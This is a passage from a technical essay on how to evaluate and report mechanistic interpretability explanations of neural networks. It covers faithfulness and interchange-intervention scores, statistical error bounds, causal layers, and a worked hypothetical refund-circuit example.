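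The faithfulness score was based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs of the full network and the circuit on 100 prompts. Behaviour was measured, always with resampling, as the share of the circuit's answers on 100 new prompts that matched the full network's. For Greater-Than, a task about completing years, valid answers were counted instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with worse behaviour has the higher faithfulness score.

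InterpBench task 97 has a known circuit of 127 connections. The procedure gave 179 alternatives, which form 15,931 pairs. The table shows the share of pairs misranked for this task and three others. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
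| InterpBench 97 | 4.5% (11.63) | 9.9% (23.02) | 18.2% (23.15) |
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.75) | 24.7% (6.27) | 19.5% (14.99) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.21) | 6.2% (1.09) | 53.4% (25.52) |
| InterpBench 93 | 1.2% (1.71) | 1.9% (9.88) | 70.1% (54.92) |

Chance would misrank about half the pairs, so the score does far better than chance on task 97. Picking the higher-scoring circuit from a random pair loses about 0.5 points of behaviour on average with resampling, 2.3 with mean ablation and 4.2 with zero ablation (each misranking rate multiplied by its loss). On task 93, zero ablation does worse than chance, and the loss is very large.

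On task 97, no alternative that behaved worse than the known circuit scored higher than it. A benchmark that checks only whether the right circuit scores best would therefore have passed all three methods. In practice, researchers don't have the right circuit and must use the score to choose among imperfect ones.

Geng and colleagues also ran four automated methods for finding circuits and compared circuits found by the same method. In the pretrained models, with resampling, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs. The average loss was only about 1 to 2 points, presumably because a single method tends to find circuits that behave alike. With zero ablation, the score misranked roughly 38% to 44% of pairs, and the loss averaged 11.75 points for one method.

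They attribute the errors to what they call context distortion, meaning that the circuit's components still depend on signals from outside it, and the substitutes change the conditions under which the components work. To test this, they chose 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the full network's own signals on some of the dropped connections, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. For 96 of the pairs, some combination corrected the ranking on both sets. For 60, restoring the incoming signals of about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

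This is good evidence that the substitute signals affect the ranking. It doesn't show how often they are the main cause, because the team counted a pair as corrected if any combination succeeded and had chosen the pairs because they were misranked. Geng and colleagues add that the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute, so they offer restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

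These figures mix two kinds of failure. The measure of behaviour always used resampling, so when the misranking rate for task 97 rises from 4.5% to 18.2%, only the intervention used for the score has changed. The 4.5% needs another explanation, because in that case the score used resampling too. The two measures still used different prompts, and the score compared whole probability distributions while the measure of behaviour compared single answers. Changing the score's output measure did not help. Across all fourteen tasks, resampling misranked 3.7% of the pairs with Kullback-Leibler divergence, 6.1% with differences in log-odds and 5.2% with differences in probability.

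The experiment shows that the circuit with the better behaviour does not always get the better faithfulness score. It does not show how often the better score goes to a circuit with the wrong mechanism, because two circuits can give the same answers by different mechanisms.

### Explaining fewer inputs more accurately

The choice of inputs also affects the score, because all bases and sources come from them. An IIA of 70% could mean that each input fails in some interventions, or that the explanation is right for most inputs and useless for the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* distinguishes these cases by letting different high-level models explain different inputs.

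In one experiment, GPT-2 small had learned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. A high-level model might add the first two and then the third, or keep the third separate until the end. A trivial model computes the whole sum in one step and passes it on. This model had an IIA of 100% at every network layer, because swapping the final answer always swaps the output. But it explains nothing about how the network adds, so the paper defines the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial model.

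The procedure for assigning inputs to high-level models first runs all the interchange interventions between pairs of inputs. For each model, it then builds a group by adding inputs, starting with those that did best in these interventions and stopping before IIA within the group falls below a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to the corresponding model, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs.

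The clearest numbers come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". This task has only 64 possible inputs, and the tests used network layer 10.

| Required IIA | One high-level model | Two combined |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 50% of inputs or fewer | 75% or 88%, depending on the pair |
| 80% | all inputs | all inputs |

The pattern was the same on the addition task, with 1,000 inputs and tests at network layer 7. Combining models helped when the required IIA was between 90% and 100% and made no difference at 80%.

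The lower row shows how much the result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 80%, several different accounts of what network layer 10 stores each explain every input, so the score can't be used to choose between them. At 100%, each account explains at most half the inputs. An IIA for a selected group of inputs therefore means little unless the share of inputs in that group is also reported.

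The 100% accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because the procedure chose the groups using the same interventions that provide the score. Perfect accuracy was a condition for membership in a group, so it doesn't test the model's predictions. New inputs would provide a real test, but the logic task has none left. The score also covers only interventions whose base and source belong to the same group. If a model explains half the inputs perfectly, its score covers only a quarter of the possible pairs. If two models split 56 of the 64 inputs into groups of 32 and 24, they together explain 88% of the inputs, but their perfect score covers only about 39% of the pairs. The map and the output comparison may be sound in this case, but the set of interventions is incomplete.

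## Estimating the error from a finite number of runs

An IIA score has a definite value once researchers fix the alignment map, the test interventions and the output comparison. They usually have to estimate that value, because even 10,000 test inputs give 100 million base-source pairs for a single variable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to calculate valid margins of error for these estimates.

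The first step is to state what the score averages over. Let D be a distribution over inputs, Π the intervention distribution, and Y(X, I) a score between 0 and 1 for intervention I on input X. The target is

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

For IIA, Y is 1 if the two models' outputs differ and 0 if they match. θ is then the mean per-input disagreement, and IIA is 1 − θ, which Asiaee calls fidelity. Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit, so an evaluator has to cap it first, which changes the quantity being estimated.

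The total variation distance between two output distributions is harder to estimate because it isn't an average of scores from single runs. Suppose two identical models choose among 1,000 equally likely outputs, and an evaluator runs each model 1,000 times. The measured distance will be about 0.52 on average, although the true distance is 0. Per-input disagreement doesn't have this problem, and an upper bound on its mean still bounds the mean L2 error.

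### Fixing the number of runs in advance

If the evaluator chooses the number of runs n beforehand and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of θ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A half-width of 0.01 therefore needs ln(40)/(2 · 0.01²) runs, or about 18,400. Halving the half-width takes four times as many.

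This bound holds for any scores between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable ones. If the models disagree on 5% of runs, the usual normal approximation gives a half-width of 0.01 after only about 1,800 runs.

The runs also have to be independent, which is easy to overlook with IIA. A hundred inputs give 9,900 ordered pairs of different inputs, but at most 50 pairs that share no input. For a claim about new inputs, Hoeffding's guarantee for the average over all the pairs is only as strong as for 50 independent runs, so the half-width is 0.19 rather than the 0.014 that 9,900 independent pairs would give.

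Someone who tests all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and reports the one with the lowest measured error will tend to underestimate that head's true error. Dividing δ by 144 makes all the intervals valid together, but each head then needs about 43,300 runs for a half-width of 0.01. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features that pass.

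Even a corrected interval describes only the explanations that were tested. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the data or settings could make circuit-discovery methods find very different circuits, so a narrow interval around one circuit's score doesn't show that a second search would find the same circuit.

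### Checking the results during the test

Evaluators often look at the results after a few hundred runs and decide whether to continue. A 95% interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time at any one check, but the chance that it misses at least once over several checks is higher. Stopping as soon as the result looks good makes it more likely that the reported interval is one that misses.

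A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain θ. Asiaee's simplest version splits the permitted error probability δ over all possible sample sizes, giving δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²) to the interval after n runs. These amounts add up to δ, so the evaluator can check the interval after every run and stop at any time, but the intervals are wider than they would be for a sample size fixed in advance.

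| Half-width at 95% confidence | Runs, if fixed in advance | Runs, with unlimited checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 889 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 4,172 |
| 0.01 | about 18,400 | about 139,400 |

A less flexible schedule needs fewer runs. An evaluator who commits to ten checks can assign each a tenth of δ, and then needs about 30,000 runs for a half-width of 0.01.

### Betting against a candidate value

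Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed a more efficient confidence sequence in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). To test whether the mean error could be m, the evaluator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(Y − m),

where Y is the new score and λ is a bet chosen from earlier results. If the mean really is m, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At 95% confidence, the evaluator rejects m once the capital reaches 20. The interval contains every m that has survived so far.

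Suppose m is 0.1 and the models keep agreeing. Asiaee limits bets to between −1/2 and 1/2. At λ = −1/2, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. The capital would then pass 20, which is enough to reject an error of 0.1, after 62 agreements in a row. The strategy needs 64 because it starts with a bet of zero and takes a few runs to build up. Without the limit, a larger bet could reach 20 after 29 agreements, but a single disagreement would reduce the capital to zero, where it would stay.

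Betting saves runs when the scores vary little, as they do when two models nearly always agree. In Asiaee's experiments, it cut the number of runs needed to certify a score by a factor of 10 to 30.

### Steering the tests towards failures

After finding a few failures, an evaluator may want to try more interventions like them, but the plain average of the scores would then overstate the error. To correct for this, Asiaee draws each intervention from a mixture, using the target distribution Π with probability 1 − α and a distribution aimed at likely failures with probability α, and multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. The evaluator can change the second distribution at any time before seeing the next score, and the weighted average still estimates θ.

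For example, suppose 1% of interventions always fail and the rest never do. If α is 0.3 and the steering is perfect, failing interventions make up 0.7 · 1% + 30% = 30.7% of the tests. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, about 0.033, so the weighted mean is still 0.01. The weighted scores have a standard deviation of 0.015, compared with 0.099 for ordinary sampling.

Real steering is less accurate, and weights above 1 can make the estimate noisier. The largest possible weight is 1/(1 − α), or 1.43 here, which roughly doubles the number of runs that Hoeffding's bound requires. Asiaee compared three sampling methods on pruned image classifiers, using betting intervals and five repetitions of each test.

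| Sampling | Median runs to show fidelity below 0.70 | Median runs to show fidelity of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 88 | 1,217 |
| Steering by size of outgoing weights | 201 | 1,708 |
| Steering by failures so far | 118 | 3,800 |

Asiaee concludes that steering is more useful for finding failures than for certifying high scores. The doubt about certifying high scores is well supported, but the claim that steering helps find failures is weaker, since ordinary sampling had the lowest median in both tests. About 45% of runs failed in the first test, so there was little need to search for failures. The comparison doesn't show how well steering works when failures are rare.

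### Results on MNIST and GPT-2 small

The image classifiers came from a network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits with over 98% accuracy. Asiaee simplified its 512-unit second hidden layer. Variance-based pruning removed the units whose activations varied least, while affine replacement merged units using learned linear functions plus constants. In each test, each remaining unit independently took its value from a second image with a fixed probability. The table shows the results with 256 units kept.

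| Method | Fidelity, swap probability 0.5 | Fidelity, swap probability 0.1 | Runs to certify 0.90 at 0.1, Hoeffding | The same, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Affine replacement | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Random pruning | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

A swap probability of 0.1 changes about 26 of the 256 units, and a probability of 0.5 changes about 128. The affine replacement is therefore a good summary under mild interventions but a poor one under severe ones. More runs would only make both figures more precise. No simplified network reached 0.90 at the higher swap probability.

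At the lower swap probability, certifying a fidelity of 0.95 for variance-based pruning took 252 runs with betting and 6,888 with Hoeffding. For affine replacement, it took 342 and 9,849 runs, respectively. The ranking of the methods also depended on how many units remained. With 64 units, affine replacement scored 0.929 and variance-based pruning 0.633.

Variance-based pruning needed 64 runs, the minimum for this betting strategy. An unpruned copy of the network, which never disagrees with the original, also needed 64, so the pruned network probably had no disagreements before the test stopped. The certificate shows only that fidelity is at least 0.90, even though the longer-run estimate is 0.990.

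Comparing two explanations on the same inputs and interventions can reveal smaller differences between them. At the higher swap probability, affine replacement disagreed with the original network 3.3 percentage points less often than random pruning did. The interval's half-width was 6.7 points under Hoeffding and 1.6 under betting, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Each test started from a corrupted prompt and restored the circuit's activations from the clean prompt. The score was the share of the lost log-odds that this recovered, clipped to between 0 and 1. The mean recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for every circuit. After 2,000 runs, the half-width was about 0.070 with Hoeffding and 0.005 with betting.

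For the 13-head circuit, the betting method took 102 runs to certify a recovery of 0.90 and 357 to certify 0.95. The Hoeffding method took 1,875 runs to certify 0.90 and did not certify 0.95 within 2,000. The 3-head circuit was also certified at 0.90, after 110 runs, so passing that threshold is no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

Another MNIST experiment varied how outputs were compared. At a swap probability of 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 with 0–1 disagreement and 0.578 with capped Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the two intervals were about 0.03 apart. More runs wouldn't make these figures agree, because they estimate different quantities. At swap probabilities of 0.2 or less, the intervals overlapped, but this is weak evidence that the choice of comparison didn't matter there, because the intervals were 0.067 wide and couldn't separate a fidelity of 0.94 from one of 0.99.

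Asiaee also checked how often the intervals contained the true value. In the most demanding test, the evaluator looked at the interval after every ten runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Betting intervals contained the true value in 93.0% of 500 trials. Their nominal level in this test was 90%, according to the appendix, rather than the 95% used in the other experiments. At nominal levels of 95% and 99%, coverage was 96.6% and 99.2%. Hoeffding intervals contained the true value every time, because they are wider than necessary.

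### What a sample without failures leaves open

If each run has probability p of failing, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" and warns that seeing no side effects does not show that a treatment has none.

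After 18,400 runs without a failure, the mean error is therefore below about 0.00016. But if one intervention in a million fails completely, the worst-case error is 1, and there is a 98% chance that those runs include no such failure. An evaluator would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Such failures can matter because large-scale use can make improbable events almost certain to happen eventually, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

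*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the total probability of all failure modes that testing has not yet revealed, and the bound remains valid under repeated checking. It doesn't bound how badly the system fails in those cases, and it doesn't cover interventions that the test distribution never produces.

An evaluator can support a worst-case claim by trying every intervention, which is feasible for the True-False network because it has only 32 interchange interventions. If there are 1,000 interventions but too many inputs, an evaluator can test each intervention on a sample of inputs. Estimating all 1,000 mean errors to within 0.01, with 95% confidence that every estimate is that accurate, takes about 53,000 runs per intervention, or 53 million in total. Estimating the average error across all the interventions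 with the same accuracy and confidence takes about 18,400 runs in total. Even 53 million runs can't show whether the worst intervention fails on a particular untested input.

Knowing a model's structure can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an intervention sets one activation to a value between 0 and 1, and the error can't change by more than 2 for each unit of change in that value. Testing at intervals of 0.01 leaves every value within 0.005 of a tested one, so the largest error can exceed the largest tested error by at most 0.01. This takes 101 settings for one activation and 101² for two, and the number soon becomes unmanageable as more activations are added.

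The remaining option is to prove that the error stays within a bound, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They connected a network and a circuit to the same input and used a verification program to prove that the two outputs stayed within a set tolerance of each other throughout a continuous region around the test images. Of the circuits chosen by sampling inputs instead, only 9.5% to 46.5% met this standard, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling. The researchers also verified circuits against every activation that inputs from a region could produce in the components outside the circuit, which is a worst-case L2 claim. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% met that standard.

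All these experiments used small vision models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of networks similar to language models, but only for one-layer transformers with no MLP, on a toy task. Understanding the network better made the proofs shorter, but many small, unstructured errors added up and were a major obstacle. The bounds apply to average performance, so they remove sampling error but don't rule out individual failures.

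### What data each causal layer needs

An evaluator can estimate L1 errors from ordinary logs, but only the runs in which the evidence occurs help to estimate an error conditional on that evidence. If the evidence occurs in 1% of runs, getting 18,400 relevant observations takes about 1.84 million runs. This hundredfold increase is the same 1/P(**x**) factor that weakened the bounds on conditional errors. An evaluator who can recognise the evidence in the input can select suitable inputs before running the network, but if the evidence is an activation pattern, the network usually has to run first.

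At L2, the evaluator sets the rare value directly, so every run is useful. But this requires the ability to intervene, and more logs are no substitute. In Park and Lee's example, where the patient's age reverses the ranking of two treatments, more records would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. Someone with a neural network's weights can intervene on its activations, but prompt access alone only allows changes to the input.

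Answering an L3 question requires several outcomes for the same case. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) challenges the common belief that no experiment can sample from a counterfactual distribution. Park and Lee use this idea to study systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of an input for the same unit, and they caution that some counterfactuals can be defined but not sampled by experiment. In a deterministic network, replaying an input under every intervention gives one draw from the joint distribution of outcomes, so about 18,400 inputs are enough to estimate the probability of a given combination of outcomes to within 0.01. Conditioning on evidence again reduces the number of useful cases.

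For sampled text, the evaluator also has to replay the random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats sampling a token as adding random noise to each candidate's log-probability and picking the candidate with the highest total. Running the changed model with the same noise gives the counterfactual text. If nobody recorded the noise, the method samples noise that could have produced the original text, so the results depend on the assumed sampler. In experiments, common ways of editing a model had considerable unwanted effects on the text.

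Exact replay can fail even without sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial language models can give different answers to the same prompt even when set to always choose the most probable token. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how the totals are rounded. LMSYS offers a deterministic mode that removes this dependence on batch size. On other systems, an evaluator can find out how much of the measured disagreement comes from the server by running each input twice without any intervention.

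## What an interpretability result should report

Interpretability papers usually give a score for an explanation, but often leave out the information needed to interpret it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that patching a component does not activate a normally dormant pathway. None of the ten had a section stating these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that inference requires. One person chose and coded the papers, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A second audit covered 30 papers and also found no such sections, but its two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not reveal a section in the main text.

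Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as making a claim at a higher causal layer than the method supports, as when a paper uses a probe to conclude that a network "encodes" a concept. A language model made these judgments, with some human checking. When seven models repeated the classification, this figure ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

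The vocabulary is unsettled even within the audit's own materials. "Encodes" is an L3 claim in the codebook but an L1 claim in the checklist for authors, and interchange interventions are L2 in the codebook but L3 in the checklist. Authors therefore need to report which quantities they compared as well as the causal layer.

### Four examples of current practice

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for evaluating interpretability methods. It has five dimensions: whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the findings are, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether people can use the explanation. The table compares this framework with three studies.

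| | *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* | Asiaee | Geng and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal layer | L2 | L2 | L2 | L1 and L2, not separated |
| Distance | 0–1 disagreement | 0–1 disagreement, capped divergences, share of log-odds recovered | Kullback-Leibler divergence, answer agreement | Several, including changes in performance and reconstruction error |
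| Averaging | Mean for each variable and network layer | Mean | Mean over prompts | Mostly means over prompts |
| Intervention distribution | Pairs of task inputs | Random swaps at several stated rates, or restoring a fixed circuit | Signals from three other prompts, averages or zeros | Left to the user |
| Uncertainty | Comparison of three subspace sizes | Confidence sequences | Paired bootstrap over prompts | Asks for uncertainty estimates |
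| Baseline | Trivial model | Random pruning, unpruned copy | Altered circuits of equal size | Random components of equal number, among others |

The framework does not divide its measures by causal layer. For example, its completeness measures include both the share of activation variance that a reconstruction fails to explain (L1) and the share of prompts on which an intervention has a noticeable effect (L2). It also includes a measure called counterfactual effect recovery, which is an interventional average despite its name. To compute it, one patches activations from a run on one input into a run on another and averages the share of the difference in behaviour that the patch recovers.

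Averages can also hide effects within a causal layer. The framework's necessity score compares a network's mean performance before and after researchers disable some components. Suppose that disabling them lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.4 on half the prompts and raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 on the other half. The mean is 0.6 both times, so the necessity score is 0, but the share of prompts with a noticeable effect is 100%. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report all five dimensions, which would expose this conflict, whereas reporting only the necessity score would mislead readers.

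### A minimum report

The seven items below combine published recommendations with inferences from the results in earlier sections.

| Item | Published recommendation | Inferred here |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction map | State the assumptions behind it (Lin and Liu) | State the kind of map, the fitting data and the number of attempts |
| Tested interventions | State the distributions of inputs and interventions (Asiaee) | State the weight of the null intervention |
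| Error at each causal layer | Name the layer of the method and of the claim (Joshi and colleagues) | Give each layer its own line |
| Spread of errors | Report failure cases (Barez and colleagues) | Give the mean, a high quantile and the worst observed case |
| Intervals | Use intervals that allow for repeated checking and selection (Asiaee) | |
| Baselines | Compare with random components or directions (Barez and colleagues) | Add a trivial model and an untrained network |
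| Untested questions | State the scope and the remaining alternatives (Joshi and colleagues) | List them by causal layer |

An interpretability result should report the map first because, as Lin and Liu point out, a high IIA can reflect a spurious alignment that the optimiser has learned. Readers should be able to see whether the map is linear, which inputs it was fitted on, and whether the score is the best of many locations and training runs.

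Asiaee recommends testing with several intervention distributions, from weak to strong, because fidelity can vary greatly between them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests describing every claim by its nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes, in a machine-readable form that lets others recompute the scores. This description should also include the weight of the null intervention, because the interventional error does not bound the observational error if every test intervenes on something.

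Authors should report behavioural agreement without intervention, interventional error and counterfactual error on separate lines, because one error can be small while another is large. The counterfactual line applies where authors can replay an input exactly. It should state the evidence being conditioned on and how often that evidence occurs.

When each test either succeeds or fails, a quantile of the error over runs adds nothing to the mean. If 7% of runs fail, for example, the 90th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 1. Authors should instead measure the error of each intervention, such as a particular source for a particular variable, over many base inputs, and take the quantile over interventions.

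The intervention with the highest observed error also needs a second test, on fresh inputs, to check whether it really is worse than the others. Suppose 100 interventions all have a true error of 7%, and a team tests each on 50 inputs. About nine times in ten, at least one will show an error of 16% or more by chance.

The baselines show how high a score is possible with an explanation that has no content, with an arbitrary map, or with an untrained network.

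For the last item, the checklist by Joshi and colleagues gives the example of a result that applies to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small but not to other languages, other tasks or larger models. Lin and Liu also ask authors to say what finding would count against each core assumption, and how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

### An invented refund circuit

Suppose a language model answers yes or no to refund requests, always giving its most probable answer. A team claims that a circuit in the model checks six conditions, including that the customer has a receipt, and approves a request only if all six hold. The high-level model has one variable for each condition, and the team fitted a linear map on separate requests.

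For each variable, the team ran 2,000 interchange interventions, drawing a new base and source each time. It used only base requests on which the two models already agreed, and chose the pairs so that the answer should reverse in 40% of the tests. A patch that did nothing would therefore score 60%.

| Test | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention, 10,000 requests | 99% | 97.6% to 100% |
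| IIA, all six variables | 93% | 91.8% to 94.2% |
| IIA, each of five variables | 99.6% | 95.9% to 100% |
| IIA, receipt variable | 60% | 56.3% to 63.7% |
| Approved requests: what if there had been no receipt? (400 tests) | 2% | 0% to 8.8% |
| IIA, random alignment | 61% | 59.8% to 62.2% |
| IIA, untrained network after the same search | 64% | 62.8% to 65.2% |
| IIA, trivial model | 100% | 98.8% to 100% |

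The intervals use Hoeffding's inequality, with a correction for six comparisons in the single-variable rows. A quantile would add nothing because six variables are few enough to list.

The mean of 93% obscures the failure. With six equally weighted variables, five perfect scores and one of 58% would average 93%. The receipt variable scored 60%, no better than a patch with no effect. Changing it reversed the answer in 16 of the 800 tests where it should have.

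The counterfactual line is about individual customers. In 400 of the tests, the team started from an approved request and replaced its receipt variable with the one from a request without a receipt. The high-level model refused all 400, but the network approved 392. Anyone who used the high-level model to say what this patch would have done to an approved request would nearly always be wrong.

The team may write: "On requests where the two models already agreed, replacing any one of five variables gave the predicted answer in 99.6% of tests, but the proposed location for the receipt variable failed."

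A paper should not conclude from 99% agreement and 93% IIA that the network decides refunds by checking six conditions. The 99% was measured on ordinary requests, and it could be just as high if the network relied on something that usually accompanies a receipt instead of the receipt itself. The 93% is an average over all six conditions, including one that failed the test.

The team also cannot conclude that the network ignores receipts. Half of the 800 tests started from requests whose only fault was a missing receipt, and the network had refused them, so some other part of its activations must carry information about the missing receipt or something correlated with it. Editing the receipt out of the request's text would help to show which. The team should also report that it never replaced two variables at once and never tried activation values that no request produces.

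### Cost, comparability and the case for interventional error alone

The most practical objection is the amount of computation required. Barez and colleagues concede that evaluating all five of their dimensions could take prohibitive resources in large studies. The minimum report needs less because much of it reuses the same runs. In the refund example, 12,000 interventions take about 36,000 runs of the network if each needs a source run, a base run and a patched run. Splitting the results by variable and answering the counterfactual question require no more runs. Measuring behavioural agreement adds 10,000. Testing the untrained network adds the most, because it requires a second search and another 36,000 runs.

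Authors who lack the resources to report an item can say so. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes that authors who can't follow a guideline should estimate the uncertainty this causes, and that work without such an estimate should carry the label "largely uncertain". Authors may also fill in the extra lines without thinking. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk in their own proposal and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory checklists.

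A second objection is that a field needs one comparable number to see whether its methods are improving. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* ranks methods for finding circuits by the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Because all entrants face the same test, a larger area is evidence of a better method for that test, even if the number is hard to interpret by itself. This is a good argument for ranking methods by one number, but a leaderboard can do that and still show other measures. Geng and colleagues found 1,471 pairs of equally sized circuits in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the network's answers at least five percentage points less often, even when both measures used resampling. Such pairs were a small minority, but only a second measure could reveal them.

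The strongest objection is that interventional error is enough for most purposes. People who edit or steer a network mainly want to know how often an edit has the predicted effect. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar, pragmatic view held by Neel Nanda and others, that researchers should judge interpretability by success on well-chosen proxy tasks. They reply that success on a proxy task generalizes to other situations only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. That is a good reason to test more kinds of interventions and inputs, but it doesn't show that everyone needs to know the counterfactual error.

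For a deterministic network with recorded inputs, IIA limits the joint counterfactual error, so a separate line for counterfactual error adds little for readers interested only in averages. The line matters for questions about individual cases, such as whether a particular output would have been harmful without an intervention. In the refund example, the average interventional error was 7%, but the error for approved customers without a receipt was 98%. Authors can leave the line out, and state that they did, if their results will never be used for such questions. The line for behavioural agreement is worth keeping because it takes little extra work and most intervention tests omit the null intervention.

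A single number suffices in a few situations. If the tests match the intended use and the user cares only about the overall failure rate, the mean error and its interval are enough. If a team has tried every possible intervention on every input, including the null intervention, and found no disagreement, it needs to report only a score of 100% for what those tests cover. Anyone who can accept an error as large as a proven upper limit on the worst case doesn't need the mean or the quantiles either.
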